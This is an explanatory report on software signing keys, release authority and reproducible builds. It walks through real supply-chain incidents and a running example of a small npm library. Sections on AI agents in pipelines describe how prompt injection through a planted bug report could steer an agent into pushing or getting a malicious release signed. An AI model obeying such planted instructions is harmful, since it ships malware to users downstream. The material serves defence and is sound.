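# Signing keys and release authority when AI agents work in software build pipelines

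## How software is signed and released, and who can do it

A software supply chain is the series of people, machines and services that turn source code into a program on somebody's computer. Signing keys and release authority control its last steps. A signing key is a secret number that a publisher uses to sign a finished file so that others can check where the file came from. Release authority is the power to deliver a new version to users, and it can depend on a key, a password-like token, an account or a colleague's approval. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and credentials to carry out tasks in several steps, now write and review changes, and in some projects they run the release.

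A small JavaScript library that formats dates can illustrate the steps. The library is imaginary but set up like many real ones. Its two maintainers, Ines and Tomas, keep the source code on GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft. They publish the library through npm, the main public registry of installable JavaScript software, which GitHub owns. Ines has just fixed a bug in how the library handles leap years.

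### From a commit to a stranger's machine

Ines saves her fix as a commit, a recorded change to the source, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main version. Tomas reads it and merges it. Anyone who has write access to the repository or controls the server that stores it can change the source at this stage. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting the software supply chain, lists a real case of each. At the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. At PHP, the programming language, attackers broke into the project's code server and inserted two malicious commits. A second reader could have caught the SushiSwap change, but a review rule is little help against someone who controls the server that enforces it.

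Merging changes nothing for users yet, because they install an artifact, which is the finished file, in this case a compressed package. To make one, Tomas marks the merged commit with a tag, a label such as "2.4.1". The tag starts the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source into an artifact and publish it. These steps run on a runner, a temporary machine that GitHub provides for the job. The runner fetches the source, downloads the other packages the library depends on, runs the tests and packs the file.

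Many parties can change the result at this stage, including whoever wrote the workflow file that lists the steps, the developers of every package and tool those steps download, anyone who can write to the cache of downloads that one run leaves for the next, and the operator of the build platform. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and added malicious behaviour during each build, so reading the source would not have revealed it. If a build is reproducible, meaning that it gives the same file, bit for bit, every time, an outsider can catch this kind of attack by repeating the build and comparing the files. Attackers can also use dependencies. In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled one innocuous package that others relied on and published a malicious version with no matching change in its source.

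To tie the finished file to its origin, a computer first derives a short number, called a hash, from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The registry then combines the package's name, version number and hash into a line of text and signs that line, as npm's *About registry signatures* describes. It produces the signature with a secret number, the signing key. npm publishes a matching number, the public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits the line. If someone later swaps the file, the hash and the line both change, so the old signature no longer fits.

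npm keeps its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without handing out the key, according to GitHub's *Introducing even more security enhancements to npm* (2022). So neither Ines nor Tomas has a signing key at all. Makers of desktop programs often do, and their users face a further problem: how to know that a public key really belongs to the company whose name is on the program. A code-signing certificate answers it. This is a document in which a recognised authority, after checking the company's identity, ties the key to the name. Certificates expire, and under the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the requirements, those issued since 1 March 2026 may last at most 460 days.

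The US standards agency NIST (2018) described a signature as showing that nobody has modified the code and who controlled it at the moment of signing. A signature doesn't show who wrote the code or whether their intentions were good, so a malicious file signed with the right key passes the check.

The next step is the upload, and npm accepts a new version only from someone who can prove a right to add one. For years the usual proof was a publishing token, a secret string that maintainers stored in the pipeline's settings. Anyone with a copy can upload from anywhere until somebody cancels the token. npm warns in its documentation that tokens can be stolen or accidentally printed in pipeline logs, and that people have to replace them by hand. GitHub revoked the long-lived tokens after Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-spreading attack on npm packages, according to the developer blog philna.sh (2026).

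Many projects now use a workflow identity token, a short-lived signed statement from GitHub that identifies a pipeline run's repository and workflow. The run presents it to the registry and receives an upload token that soon expires and has narrow permissions. Registries call this trusted publishing, and Larson of the Python Software Foundation described the exchange in guidance from May 2025. This method leaves no stored secret to steal, though the run still holds valuable credentials while it lasts. The attack on Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, shows the older risk from leaked credentials. The attacker used them to put a malicious artifact directly into the storage from which customers downloaded, without needing to touch the source or the build.

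An ordinary upload to npm makes the new version installable at once. Since May 2026, all users have also had the option of staged publishing, which GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced. It holds the uploaded file in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a hardware key or a code from a phone. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for a malware scan before approving a file, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

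Finally, a stranger's machine installs the library. The stranger's project probably specifies "version 2.4 or anything newer that is compatible", so the next update can install 2.4.1 without anyone choosing it. The install program reads the registry's record for that version, which holds the file's address and hash. It downloads the file, computes its hash and compares the result with the hash in the record. npm's old blog described this as a check that the file is the one the registry intended to serve. Checking the registry's signature requires a separate command, which the stranger may never run.

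The stranger may still get a malicious file from a mirror, which is a copy of the registry that someone else operates. SLSA's list includes a researcher who ran mirrors of several popular registries and could have served malicious packages from them. The stranger may also mistype the package's name and install a look-alike. The hash will still match, because the file is exactly what the look-alike's publisher uploaded.

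### Signing, uploading and releasing

The signing key, the right to upload and the decision to release are separate things that are easily confused. A lone developer who signs a program on a laptop and puts it on a personal website controls all three, but in the date library they are held in different places.

npm holds the signing secret. A thief who stole only that could sign a doctored copy of the library that passes the signature check, but could not add a version to the registry. The thief would have to bring the file to users by some other road, such as a mirror.

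The workflow has permission to upload. Ines and Tomas can limit that permission to staging, and npm will then reject any attempt by the workflow to publish directly. With that limit, a run can add a file to the queue but can't do anything else with it. No run has access to npm's signing key.

It is harder to identify who decides to release. With staging, the maintainer who answers the second-factor challenge decides. Without staging, many pipelines publish whenever a new tag appears, and philna.sh describes several packages that were set up this way. Anyone who can push a tag to such a repository can publish a release without seeing a token or key. A project that audits its release rights by listing who has an npm password will miss these people.

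The separation also has gaps. It limits the workflow but not Ines, who can approve the workflow's uploads and, as a maintainer, can also upload by hand. Old tokens are another gap, because one forgotten token that can skip the second factor is enough to bypass the queue. npm cautions that staged publishing does not make an account more secure by itself, and urges maintainers to delete any such tokens.

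### Why release rights attract attackers

A stolen password for one company's server gives access to that server, but a stolen right to release a date library can affect every machine that installs or updates it. That includes machines whose owners have never heard of the library, because another package pulled it in. A project can depend on many packages this way. The sample output in npm's *Verifying registry signatures* shows a check of 1,640 installed packages, and each package in a project of that size has at least one person or workflow that can release a new version.

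On 11 May 2026, attackers targeted TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA's account, they got their own code to run inside TanStack's real release workflow, where it could reach the run's identity token. They used the token to upload 84 malicious artifacts across 42 packages. The worm (malicious code that copies itself onward) then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Worms spread easily through packages because many of the machines that install them belong to developers who can upload packages themselves.

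The attackers had no signing key, and no maintainer had decided to release anything. The workflow's test step caught a problem, and both runs that published malicious versions ended in failure. But the files were already public by then, because TanStack's workflow published directly and publishing required only permission to upload.

### AI agents in the pipeline

Most pipeline steps are scripts that do the same thing every time, whereas an agent reads its input, makes a plan and chooses its own actions. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on such agents, describes them as increasingly common in pipelines. It lists their usual jobs as reviewing pull requests, sorting issues (the bug reports and requests that users file), fixing failing tests and maintaining documentation.

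Suppose Ines adds an AI agent to the date library. It labels new issues, drafts fixes and comments on Tomas's pull requests. Later she also lets it prepare releases, which involves raising the version number, writing the changelog and pushing the tag. If the pipeline publishes on every new tag, the agent now has release authority, although nobody gave it a key or made it a maintainer on npm.

Agents mostly get credentials indirectly, by using whatever the machine they run on can reach. On Ines's laptop, that may be her own logged-in accounts. On a runner, it may be the access token that lets the run work on the repository, plus any secrets the workflow loads. GitHub's Agentic Workflows product uses runners to run coding agents inside GitHub's pipeline service from plain-text instructions. It was in technical preview in February 2026, according to a summary by Plushcap (2026).

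A credential's scope, the set of actions it permits, matters more when the holder chooses its own steps. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of letting agents write software from plain-language requests, points out that agents pick dependencies and modify build configurations with limited human oversight. In the date library, a change to the artifact can start with either action. The survey also warns that an agent acting as reviewer may approve a malicious change because it fails to recognise what the change means for security.

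More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests in a month, all of which a person or an automated system has to review. These figures count first drafts, so they don't show how much people rewrote afterwards or how many of the changes an agent also approved or shipped.

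Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which scripts are not. An outsider hides instructions in text that the agent has to read for its job, and the agent follows them. For example, a stranger could file a bug report about leap years that includes an instruction to the agent. The agent receives both Ines's instructions and the stranger's report as text, and may act on both. *GitInject* adopts the developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that sorts public issues on a runner with secrets and an internet connection has all three.

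### Five assumptions

Everything that protects the stranger's machine in this example depends on one or more of these assumptions:

1. Keys stay with their owners. If someone copies a signing key, its signatures go on passing the check and point to the wrong party.
2. Builds are faithful to their source. Tomas reviewed the source, and the stranger runs the artifact.
3. Someone reads the logs. SLSA's account of the TanStack attack estimates that monitoring for uploads from failed runs would have exposed it within minutes.
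4. Approvers are separate people who know what they approve. npm is introducing batches in which one maintainer can approve up to 100 package versions with a single second-factor challenge, and Ines may be approving a change that her own agent wrote.
5. Whoever holds a valid credential uses it for its purpose. npm can check that a token is genuine and covers the date library, but it has no way to check why the run, or an agent inside it, is uploading a file.

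## Signing keys: theft, misuse and revocation

A publisher with secret key *s* and public key *p* signs a file *F* by computing σ = Sign(*s*, H(*F*)), where H(*F*) is the file's hash. Anyone can then check the signature by computing Verify(*p*, H(*F*), σ), which returns yes or no.

A successful signature check proves that someone, or some machine, with access to the private key *s* used it to sign this file. It doesn't prove that the key's owner meant to sign the file, or that the file is safe to run. Even this limited proof holds only if the hash function is sound. The makers of Flame, malware discovered in 2012, passed off a file as a Windows update by exploiting MD5, an older hash function that let them prepare two different inputs with the same hash.

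In a code-signing certificate, a certificate authority ties *p* to a company's name. The certificate is public and comes with every signed file. In news reports, a "stolen certificate" usually means that someone obtained the secret key that matches *p*.

Outsiders can get a company's signature onto malware by copying the key and signing on their own machines, which is theft. They can also leave the key where it is and have the company's own equipment sign for them, which is misuse. The signatures look the same to users, but the difference matters to the company because locking up the key prevents theft and not misuse.

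### Stuxnet, Adobe and a Microsoft login key

Stuxnet was a worm designed to sabotage an industrial plant, probably in Iran. It installed drivers, which run deep inside Windows, and an unsigned driver would have aroused suspicion. The antivirus company Symantec dated the oldest Stuxnet sample it knew of to June 2009, and that sample had no signed drivers. By 25 January 2010 the attackers had a driver with a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker.

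Another antivirus firm reported the worm on 17 June 2010, and on 16 July the certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate, declaring it no longer trustworthy. The next day ESET (2010), a Slovak antivirus company, found a new Stuxnet driver signed with the certificate of a different Taiwanese firm, JMicron. VeriSign revoked that certificate on 22 July. The first revocation did little to hinder the attackers, because they could also sign as JMicron.

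ESET concluded that the JMicron certificate was stolen, because it matched the one on JMicron's genuine drivers. The match rules out an impostor who tricked VeriSign into issuing a separate certificate, but it doesn't quite rule out intruders who signed the driver on JMicron's own machines. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu. Symantec suggested that someone may have physically entered both offices, but it called its whole attack scenario speculation.

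Adobe had guarded its key more carefully. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?*, Adobe said it kept its keys in hardware security modules in physically secure facilities, and that nobody had extracted the key in question. Even so, in September 2012 the company received two malicious programs with valid Adobe signatures.

Adobe's Brad Arkin said in remarks published by SiliconANGLE (2012) that the intruders first got into another Adobe machine and from there reached a build server that had permission to request signatures. They then requested signatures from the signing service "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", and the service provided them. According to Computerwoche, Arkin also told reporters that the server's configuration did not meet Adobe's standards and that the company was investigating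 why the problem was not caught in its process for granting signing access.

Signing keys protect logins as well as software. When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft's identity system issues a login token, a signed statement of who the user is, and the mail server checks the signature. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to the Chinese government, forged such tokens with a Microsoft key. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The attackers could not use this key to ship a malicious program because it signed login tokens and not software, but the mistakes in looking after it could happen with any signing key.

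Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open government and business mailboxes too.

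The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the forgeries on 15 June 2023, using a log that only customers with a premium licence could see. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the attackers might have got the key. In September 2023 it publicly named a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure, as the most probable source. It later told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no such dump containing the key, and it corrected its public account in March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the attackers had obtained the key, or whether they had taken others.

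### How common signed malware is

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) measured the problem on Windows. The researchers started from Symantec's records of antivirus alerts on customers' computers, which covered about 70 million distinct files, 1,053,114 of them with information about a signer. They removed files with incomplete records, as well as adware and similar nuisance programs, whose makers often hold certificates in their own names. That left 153,853 signed files that they could look up on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. They counted a file as malware if at least 20 products flagged it and no more than a tenth of the labels suggested a nuisance program.

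This strict test left 325 files. A threshold of five products would have given 1,136, but the team wanted a set small enough to examine by hand. Of the 325 files, 136 had malformed signatures, most of which had apparently been copied from another program and so didn't match the file. The other 189 had correct signatures, made with the keys of 111 certificates.

The researchers then checked what else each certificate had signed. If it had signed legitimate programs as well as malware, they inferred that it belonged to a legitimate publisher and that someone else had used the key. If it had signed only malware, they suspected that the malware's makers had deceived a certificate authority into issuing it, and they looked in business directories for the company named on the certificate.

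| How the malware's makers probably got the signature | Certificates | Share revoked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They compromised an honest publisher's key | 72 | 15.3% |
| They obtained a certificate in the name of a real company | 22 | 40.9% |
| They obtained a certificate through a shell company | 5 | 80.0% |

Three more certificates belonged to developers whose machines were infected with Induc, malware that inserts itself into programs as they are compiled. The developers then signed the infected programs themselves. The team found Induc on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which belonged to developers.

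The sorting rule can't separate theft from misuse. Adobe's certificate had signed both legitimate and malicious files, so the rule would have placed it among the 72, although the key never left Adobe's hardware. The figure is better read as a count of publishers who lost control of their signatures than as a count of copied keys. Many of those publishers probably didn't know about the abuse. The researchers wrote to 23 of them, and five of the eight that replied had been unaware of it. One said that thieves may have taken its key because all of its developers had access to the machines that stored it.

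In a much larger and more recent study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,216,113 malicious Windows files with signatures of some kind. They found 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted authorities that had been used to sign malware. They could not classify most of these by cause, so their data don't show how common theft is. In 77.78% of the cases where they could identify a stolen key, the certificate was still used to sign legitimate software after the theft, which suggests that the owners hadn't noticed.

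### Why revocation can disable honest software

A certificate authority revokes a certificate by publishing its serial number in a list that computers download, or by answering queries about it online. Revocation is complicated because not every signature stops working when its certificate expires or the authority revokes it. People expect to be able to install a five-year-old program whose certificate has expired, so publishers send the file's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. A signature timestamped during the certificate's lifetime stays valid after the certificate expires.

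A timestamp can also keep malware's signature valid after the signing certificate expires. The US agency CISA noted that Windows showed no warning when it installed the Stuxnet drivers, even though Realtek's certificate had expired in June 2010. A timestamp from January 2010, before the certificate expired, would explain the missing warning.

A revocation needs an effective date because signatures are timestamped. Those made before the date remain valid, and later ones fail. Suppose a company receives a certificate on 1 January, a thief copies the key and signs malware with it on 10 March, and the company finds out on 1 June. If the certificate authority sets the date at 1 June, the malware's signature stays valid. If it chooses 10 March, the malware's signature fails, but so does that of every legitimate program the company signed in the following twelve weeks. The company may not know when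 the malware was signed, since the thief signed it elsewhere and left no record. To be safe, the authority can set the date at 1 January, which invalidates everything signed under the certificate.

Certificate authorities have set the effective dates of revocations both too early and too late. Kim and colleagues found that the revocation in Stuxnet's case took effect from the day the malware was signed, which also disabled legitimate files signed later. For seven other certificates, they found that the date was too late, so the malware's signature remained valid after the revocation. Adobe chose 10 July 2012 as the effective date for its certificate. US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012) announced that the revocation would take place on 4 October and cover all code signed after the July date. Adobe had to issue new versions of the affected Windows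 software and of three applications that also ran on Macs.

In the 2017 study, authorities had revoked only 15.3% of the compromised certificates, compared with 80% of those belonging to shell companies. This may be partly because revoking a compromised certificate can inconvenience the owner's honest customers, and a shell company has none.

Revocation also has to reach the user's computer. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) reported that some computers went on trusting revoked certificates because revocation information wasn't spread properly. The overall revocation rate had not improved by 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked 17.56% of the certificates that signed malware in their data, compared with 27 of 111, or 24.32%, in the 2017 study. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because the newer study counted a file as malicious when as few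 as three antivirus products flagged it. Still, 91,346 of its malware files passed Microsoft's signature-checking tool, including the revocation check.

### Hardware keys and shorter certificates

The industry responded to theft by moving keys out of ordinary files. In late 2016 an association of certificate authorities announced that publishers should keep signing keys only on secure hardware, such as a USB token or a hardware security module, and Microsoft told the authorities to follow the rules from 1 February 2017. Kim and colleagues checked the policies of the ten largest authorities that year and found that only Certum complied. The general switch from plain files to hardware came later, around 2023 according to SignMyCode's *460 Day Code Signing Certificate Validity*, a certificate seller's account that credits the change partly to the CA/Browser Forum.

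CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) then cut the maximum lifetime of certificates issued from 1 March 2026 from 39 months to the present 460 days. Microsoft staff proposed the change, and the Forum adopted it on 17 November 2025. Seven certificate issuers voted for it, two abstained and none opposed it.

A key copied on its first day can now be used to make valid new signatures for about 15 months, down from more than three years. A shorter lifetime also limits how many legitimate releases depend on one certificate, so revoking it does less damage. But it doesn't affect malware that already has a timestamped signature. The Stuxnet attackers would have gained little or nothing from a longer-lived certificate, because they signed one of their drivers less than six months before Realtek's certificate expired.

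Hardware protects a key only once the key is inside it. In November 2026, the certificate authority eMudhra revoked eight more of its issuing authorities, which it had earlier declared unaffected by a key compromise. It had found that a script exposed their secret keys in a computer's memory during a transfer to hardware, according to The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026). This is more serious than exposing a software publisher's key, because an issuing authority's key can create certificates in other companies' names.

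Attackers can also target the certificate issuer instead of the publisher. In *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, Antipov (July 2026) reported that 75 signatures were stolen from DigiCert, a large certificate authority, after hackers got into one of its systems through a screenshot in a support request. A publisher can't prevent this kind of theft, however well it protects its own key.

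### OpenAI's macOS certificate and the Axios compromise

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. In March 2026 attackers tricked its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, with a fake video call and took over his npm account. On 31 March they published two malicious versions, which installed a program that gave them remote control of the victim's machine. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, as did Microsoft. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* reported that the malicious versions were public for about three hours and that the affected packages had nearly 100 million weekly downloads.

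During those hours, one of OpenAI's automated workflows on GitHub downloaded and ran a malicious version. The workflow was used to sign OpenAI's Mac applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and the coding tool Codex. It had access to the signing certificate and the credentials for notarization, a step in which Apple checks a Mac app and registers it as approved. No AI agent was involved. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to two settings in the workflow. The workflow referred to a component by a movable label instead of the hash of one fixed version. It also accepted new packages without a waiting period, when a wait of even one day would have kept the malicious version out.

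OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not copied the certificate. It cited when the malicious code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps and other mitigating factors. The reasoning is plausible because workflows often load a secret only when a step needs it, and malicious code that finishes before then can't steal it. But OpenAI did not publish the sequence of events, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

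OpenAI nevertheless treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it. If the certificate had been stolen, the attackers could sign malware that looked like ChatGPT, and they would have no reason to announce the theft. OpenAI checked Apple's records of every notarization under the old certificate and recognised them all. That is good evidence that nobody had yet used the certificate to get a fake app approved, but a thief could have been waiting to use it.

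OpenAI announced the replacement certificate on 10 April and said it would revoke the old one on 8 May. Immediate revocation could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps. The company had arranged with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate, so a fake app signed with it would lack notarization and macOS would block it unless the user overrode the warning. The delay gave users time to update, and OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

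The delay was reasonable because a second party could refuse files that carried a valid signature. A publisher whose platform checks only signatures lacks that protection. It must either revoke at once and break its own software, or wait while a possible thief can still sign files.

The TanStack attack came on 11 May, three days after the revocation date. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had reached two employees' devices and taken a limited amount of credential material from source code repositories. Those repositories included signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI found no misuse but replaced its certificates again and scheduled the macOS certificate to be revoked on 12 June. After the Axios incident, it had begun to introduce waiting periods for new packages, but the two devices didn't have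 the new settings yet.

### An agent that may request signatures

Suppose Ines and Tomas also sell a desktop calendar. They keep its signing key in a hardware module behind an online signing service, and let their release agent send files to the service. Nobody can copy the key, so the hardware rule has served its purpose, but the service signs every file sent with the agent's credential. If a stranger's bug report steers the agent into building a malicious version, or the agent packages the wrong file by mistake, users receive that file with a valid signature.

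Adobe's build server was in the same position in 2012. The intruders had to break into one machine and then move to another, whereas an outsider may only need to put text where an agent will read it to misuse the agent.

The hardware still helps after a key has been misused. Ines can stop further signatures by cancelling the agent's permission, whereas a thief with a copied key could keep signing. If the service keeps records, she can also find the first bad signature and give the certificate authority an exact revocation date. Legitimate releases signed after that date will still fail verification.

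Defenders of the hardware rule can reply that a signing service can check what it is asked to sign and refuse some requests. Kim and colleagues proposed a modest form of this in 2017, in which signing tools would record each file, the time and the requester, and report them to the certificate's owner. The reports would have helped the five publishers who didn't know about the abuse, if they had read them, but would not have stopped any signatures.

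A stricter service could refuse to sign. It would need the whole file, since a hash doesn't show what a program does. It could scan the file for malware, confirm that it came from the calendar's release pipeline and from a commit that Tomas had approved, and hold anything unusual for a person to examine. Some signing schemes go further and require several parties to take part in each signature.

These checks would stop an agent that submits a file from outside the pipeline, which is roughly what the Adobe intruders did. They are weaker against new malware. Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed with a stolen key was first detected on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after signing. Part of that delay may be the time it took anyone to submit the file, but a scan at signing would probably still miss some new malware. A check on the file's origin is also reliable only if the build has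 not been compromised, and the SolarWinds attackers added their code during the build.

The service's rules also need protection. If Ines keeps them in the repository where the agent proposes changes, one careless merge could remove the check meant to restrain the agent.

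## Builds that do not match their source, and reproducible builds

Tomas reads source code, but the stranger runs a file that the build pipeline makes from it. The pipeline computes *A* = Build(*S*, *I*, *E*), where *S* is the source, *I* the build instructions and *E* the environment, meaning the compiler, the downloaded packages and everything else on the runner. Reviewers see *S* and usually *I*, and the signature covers *A*. An intruder who controls part of *E* can turn harmless source into a malicious program even if the review was careful and the signature is genuine, because neither covers the build step.

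An independent rebuild can expose such an intruder, but the tools that repeat the build may be corrupt too.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an extreme version of the problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler translates source code into a file the computer can run. Programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so they need an older version to translate each new one.

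Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would find the rule that does this, so Thompson added a second rule, which inserts both rules into the new copy when the compiler compiles its own source. An attacker could compile this version once, install it, and then delete both rules from the source. The source of both the login program and the compiler would then be clean, but every new compiler built with the installed one would still contain both rules.

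Reading the source can't reveal a corrupt compiler. An ordinary rebuild can't either, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same corrupt login program, so their files match.

David A. Wheeler published an answer in 2005 and worked it out fully in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It uses a second compiler of independent origin. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler, *c* its executable file and *t* the second compiler, and let *c*(*s*) stand for the file that *c* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the test has four steps:

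1. Compile *s* with *c* and confirm that the result is *c* again. A compiler with Thompson's rules passes this step, but one whose output varies from run to run fails it, and the comparison in step 4 would then be meaningless.
2. Compile *s* with *t* to get *c*₁ = *t*(*s*). Its bytes will differ from those of *c*, since two compilers rarely translate a program the same way, but it should behave as *s* prescribes.
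3. Compile *s* once more, this time with *c*₁, to get *c*₂ = *c*₁(*s*).
4. Compare *c*₂ with *c*, bit for bit.

If *c* matches its source *s*, then *c* and *c*₁ are both translations of *s* and produce the same output from the same input, so *c*₂ = *c*₁(*s*) = *c*(*s*) = *c*. If *c* has Thompson's rules, it contains code that is not in *s*. That code is missing from *c*₂, because *c* was not used to build *c*₂, so the comparison fails.

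The second compiler can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates *s* correctly and has no hidden rule aimed at *s*. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The test exposed the corruption. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so a compiler with a backdoor written into its source still passes.

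### CCleaner, SolarWinds and xz

Between 15 August and 12 September 2017, Piriform distributed a version of CCleaner, its clean-up program for Windows, that had a backdoor and a valid Piriform signature. About 2.27 million people used the affected software. Piriform reported that the malicious code was in the start-up routine that a compiler normally adds to a program, so even a full review of the code written by CCleaner's own developers would not have revealed it.

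In 2020, up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed a malicious update to Orion, a program for managing networks. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies where the intruders had gone further. The security company CrowdStrike found that malware on the build server replaced a single source file when a build of Orion began and restored the original afterwards. The shipped program therefore didn't match the source in the repository, because the malware changed the code between the repository and the compiler.

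Neither company published its source, so only the companies themselves could have repeated these builds, using a second server that the intruders didn't control. SolarWinds later adopted this idea by building its software in parallel in separate environments.

The attack on xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, is a harder case for reproducible builds. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became a maintainer with the right to publish releases. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz, and announced the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two large Linux distributions, but not their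 stable releases.

The xz maintainers published each release as an archive of source files, as many projects do. The archive contained a build script that matched nothing in the public repository. During the build, this script extracted the hidden payload from files that were in the repository but looked like test data. Distributions built their packages from the archive, so a rebuilder who started from the same archive would have got the same malicious package, with matching hashes. Only a comparison of the archive with the repository would have shown the discrepancy.

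### How to build the same file twice

The Debian developer Holger Levsen has worked on reproducible builds since 2014. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, says that a repeated build must use the same source, environment and instructions. The slide on why the resulting files often differ lists "timestamps" six times, build paths twice and then "all the rest", and adds that backdoors might be among the causes.

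Most of the remedies are simple:

- **Dates.** Many tools write the current time into the file they make. Maintainers substitute a fixed date, often that of the last change to the source.
- **File order.** Two machines may list the contents of the same folder in different orders, so the build sorts the names before packing them.
- **Paths.** Compilers sometimes record the folder in which they ran. The rebuilder uses a folder of the same name, or the build strips the name out.
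- **Tool versions.** A newer compiler can translate the same source differently. The publisher records the exact version of every tool, and the rebuilder installs those versions.

*Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring reproducibility, notes that some compilers also give varying output on a single machine. Fixing this requires repairing the compiler itself.

Debian records the tools used to build each package in a file that accompanies the package. Its rebuilders run a program called rebuilderd, which monitors the distribution's archive. For each package, rebuilderd reads the record, reinstalls the old tools, repeats the build and compares its own file with the one Debian distributes. Even when the files don't match, the record lets people look up which packages were built with a compiler version later found to be compromised. Cannon (2026) mentions this benefit as a side effect in *What's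 missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*.

Suppose Ines and Tomas make their date library reproducible, and three rebuilders repeat the build of version 2.4.1. Each publishes a signed statement of the hash it obtained:

| Who built the file | Start of the hash |
| --- | --- |
| Ines and Tomas's pipeline (the published file) | 7c1e |
| Rebuilder A | 7c1e |
| Rebuilder B | 7c1e |
| Rebuilder C | b904 |

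C's result may differ because C's tools left a date in the file or because an intruder controls C. But C could also be right, and the majority wrong, if the pipeline, A and B all downloaded the same malicious dependency on Monday and C ran its build on Tuesday, after the registry had removed that dependency.

Somebody has to open both files to find out. The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work across distributions, maintains diffoscope, a tool that locates the differences. If the only difference is a date, C has an innocent fault to fix. If the published file opens a network connection and C's file doesn't, Ines should withdraw the release, even though three of the four hashes agree. If A, B and C had agreed with one another but not with the published file, suspicion would have fallen on the pipeline, as it would have in the SolarWinds attack.

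The stranger's machine can't investigate this during an installation, so it needs a rule. The June report of Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration for Debian in which the installer accepts a package only if at least *m* of *n* chosen rebuilders have reproduced it. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, the stranger can install version 2.4.1. An attacker who has taken over the pipeline would also have to corrupt two rebuilders, and one rebuilder can fail without blocking the installation. With *m* = 3, the attacker would have to corrupt all three, but C's stray timestamp would block an honest release. The rule also applies to a package's dependencies, so one unreproducible dependency blocks the installation.

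### How much software is reproducible

According to Levsen, on 9 May 2026 rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in "forky", the Debian version then in development. They failed on packages from 512 sources. They could reproduce 98.3% of the packages that are the same on every type of processor. In the stable version, "trixie", they could reproduce 95.6% of the packages for PCs.

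Debian also runs a stress test that varies build conditions to provoke differences. In a snapshot by Reproducible Builds, 95.4% of forky packages for PCs passed. Gevers (2026), a member of Debian's release team, argues in *Re: bits from the release team* that the first measure matters more to users because it concerns the files they install.

Fedora aims for at least 99% reproducibility in Fedora 45, according to Levsen's *bornhack.dk talk, WIP. almost there* (2026). The Nix package collection reached 93% in 2024, and IzzyOnDroid, a store for Android apps, had reproducible builds for two-thirds of its apps in June 2026, according to that month's Reproducible Builds report.

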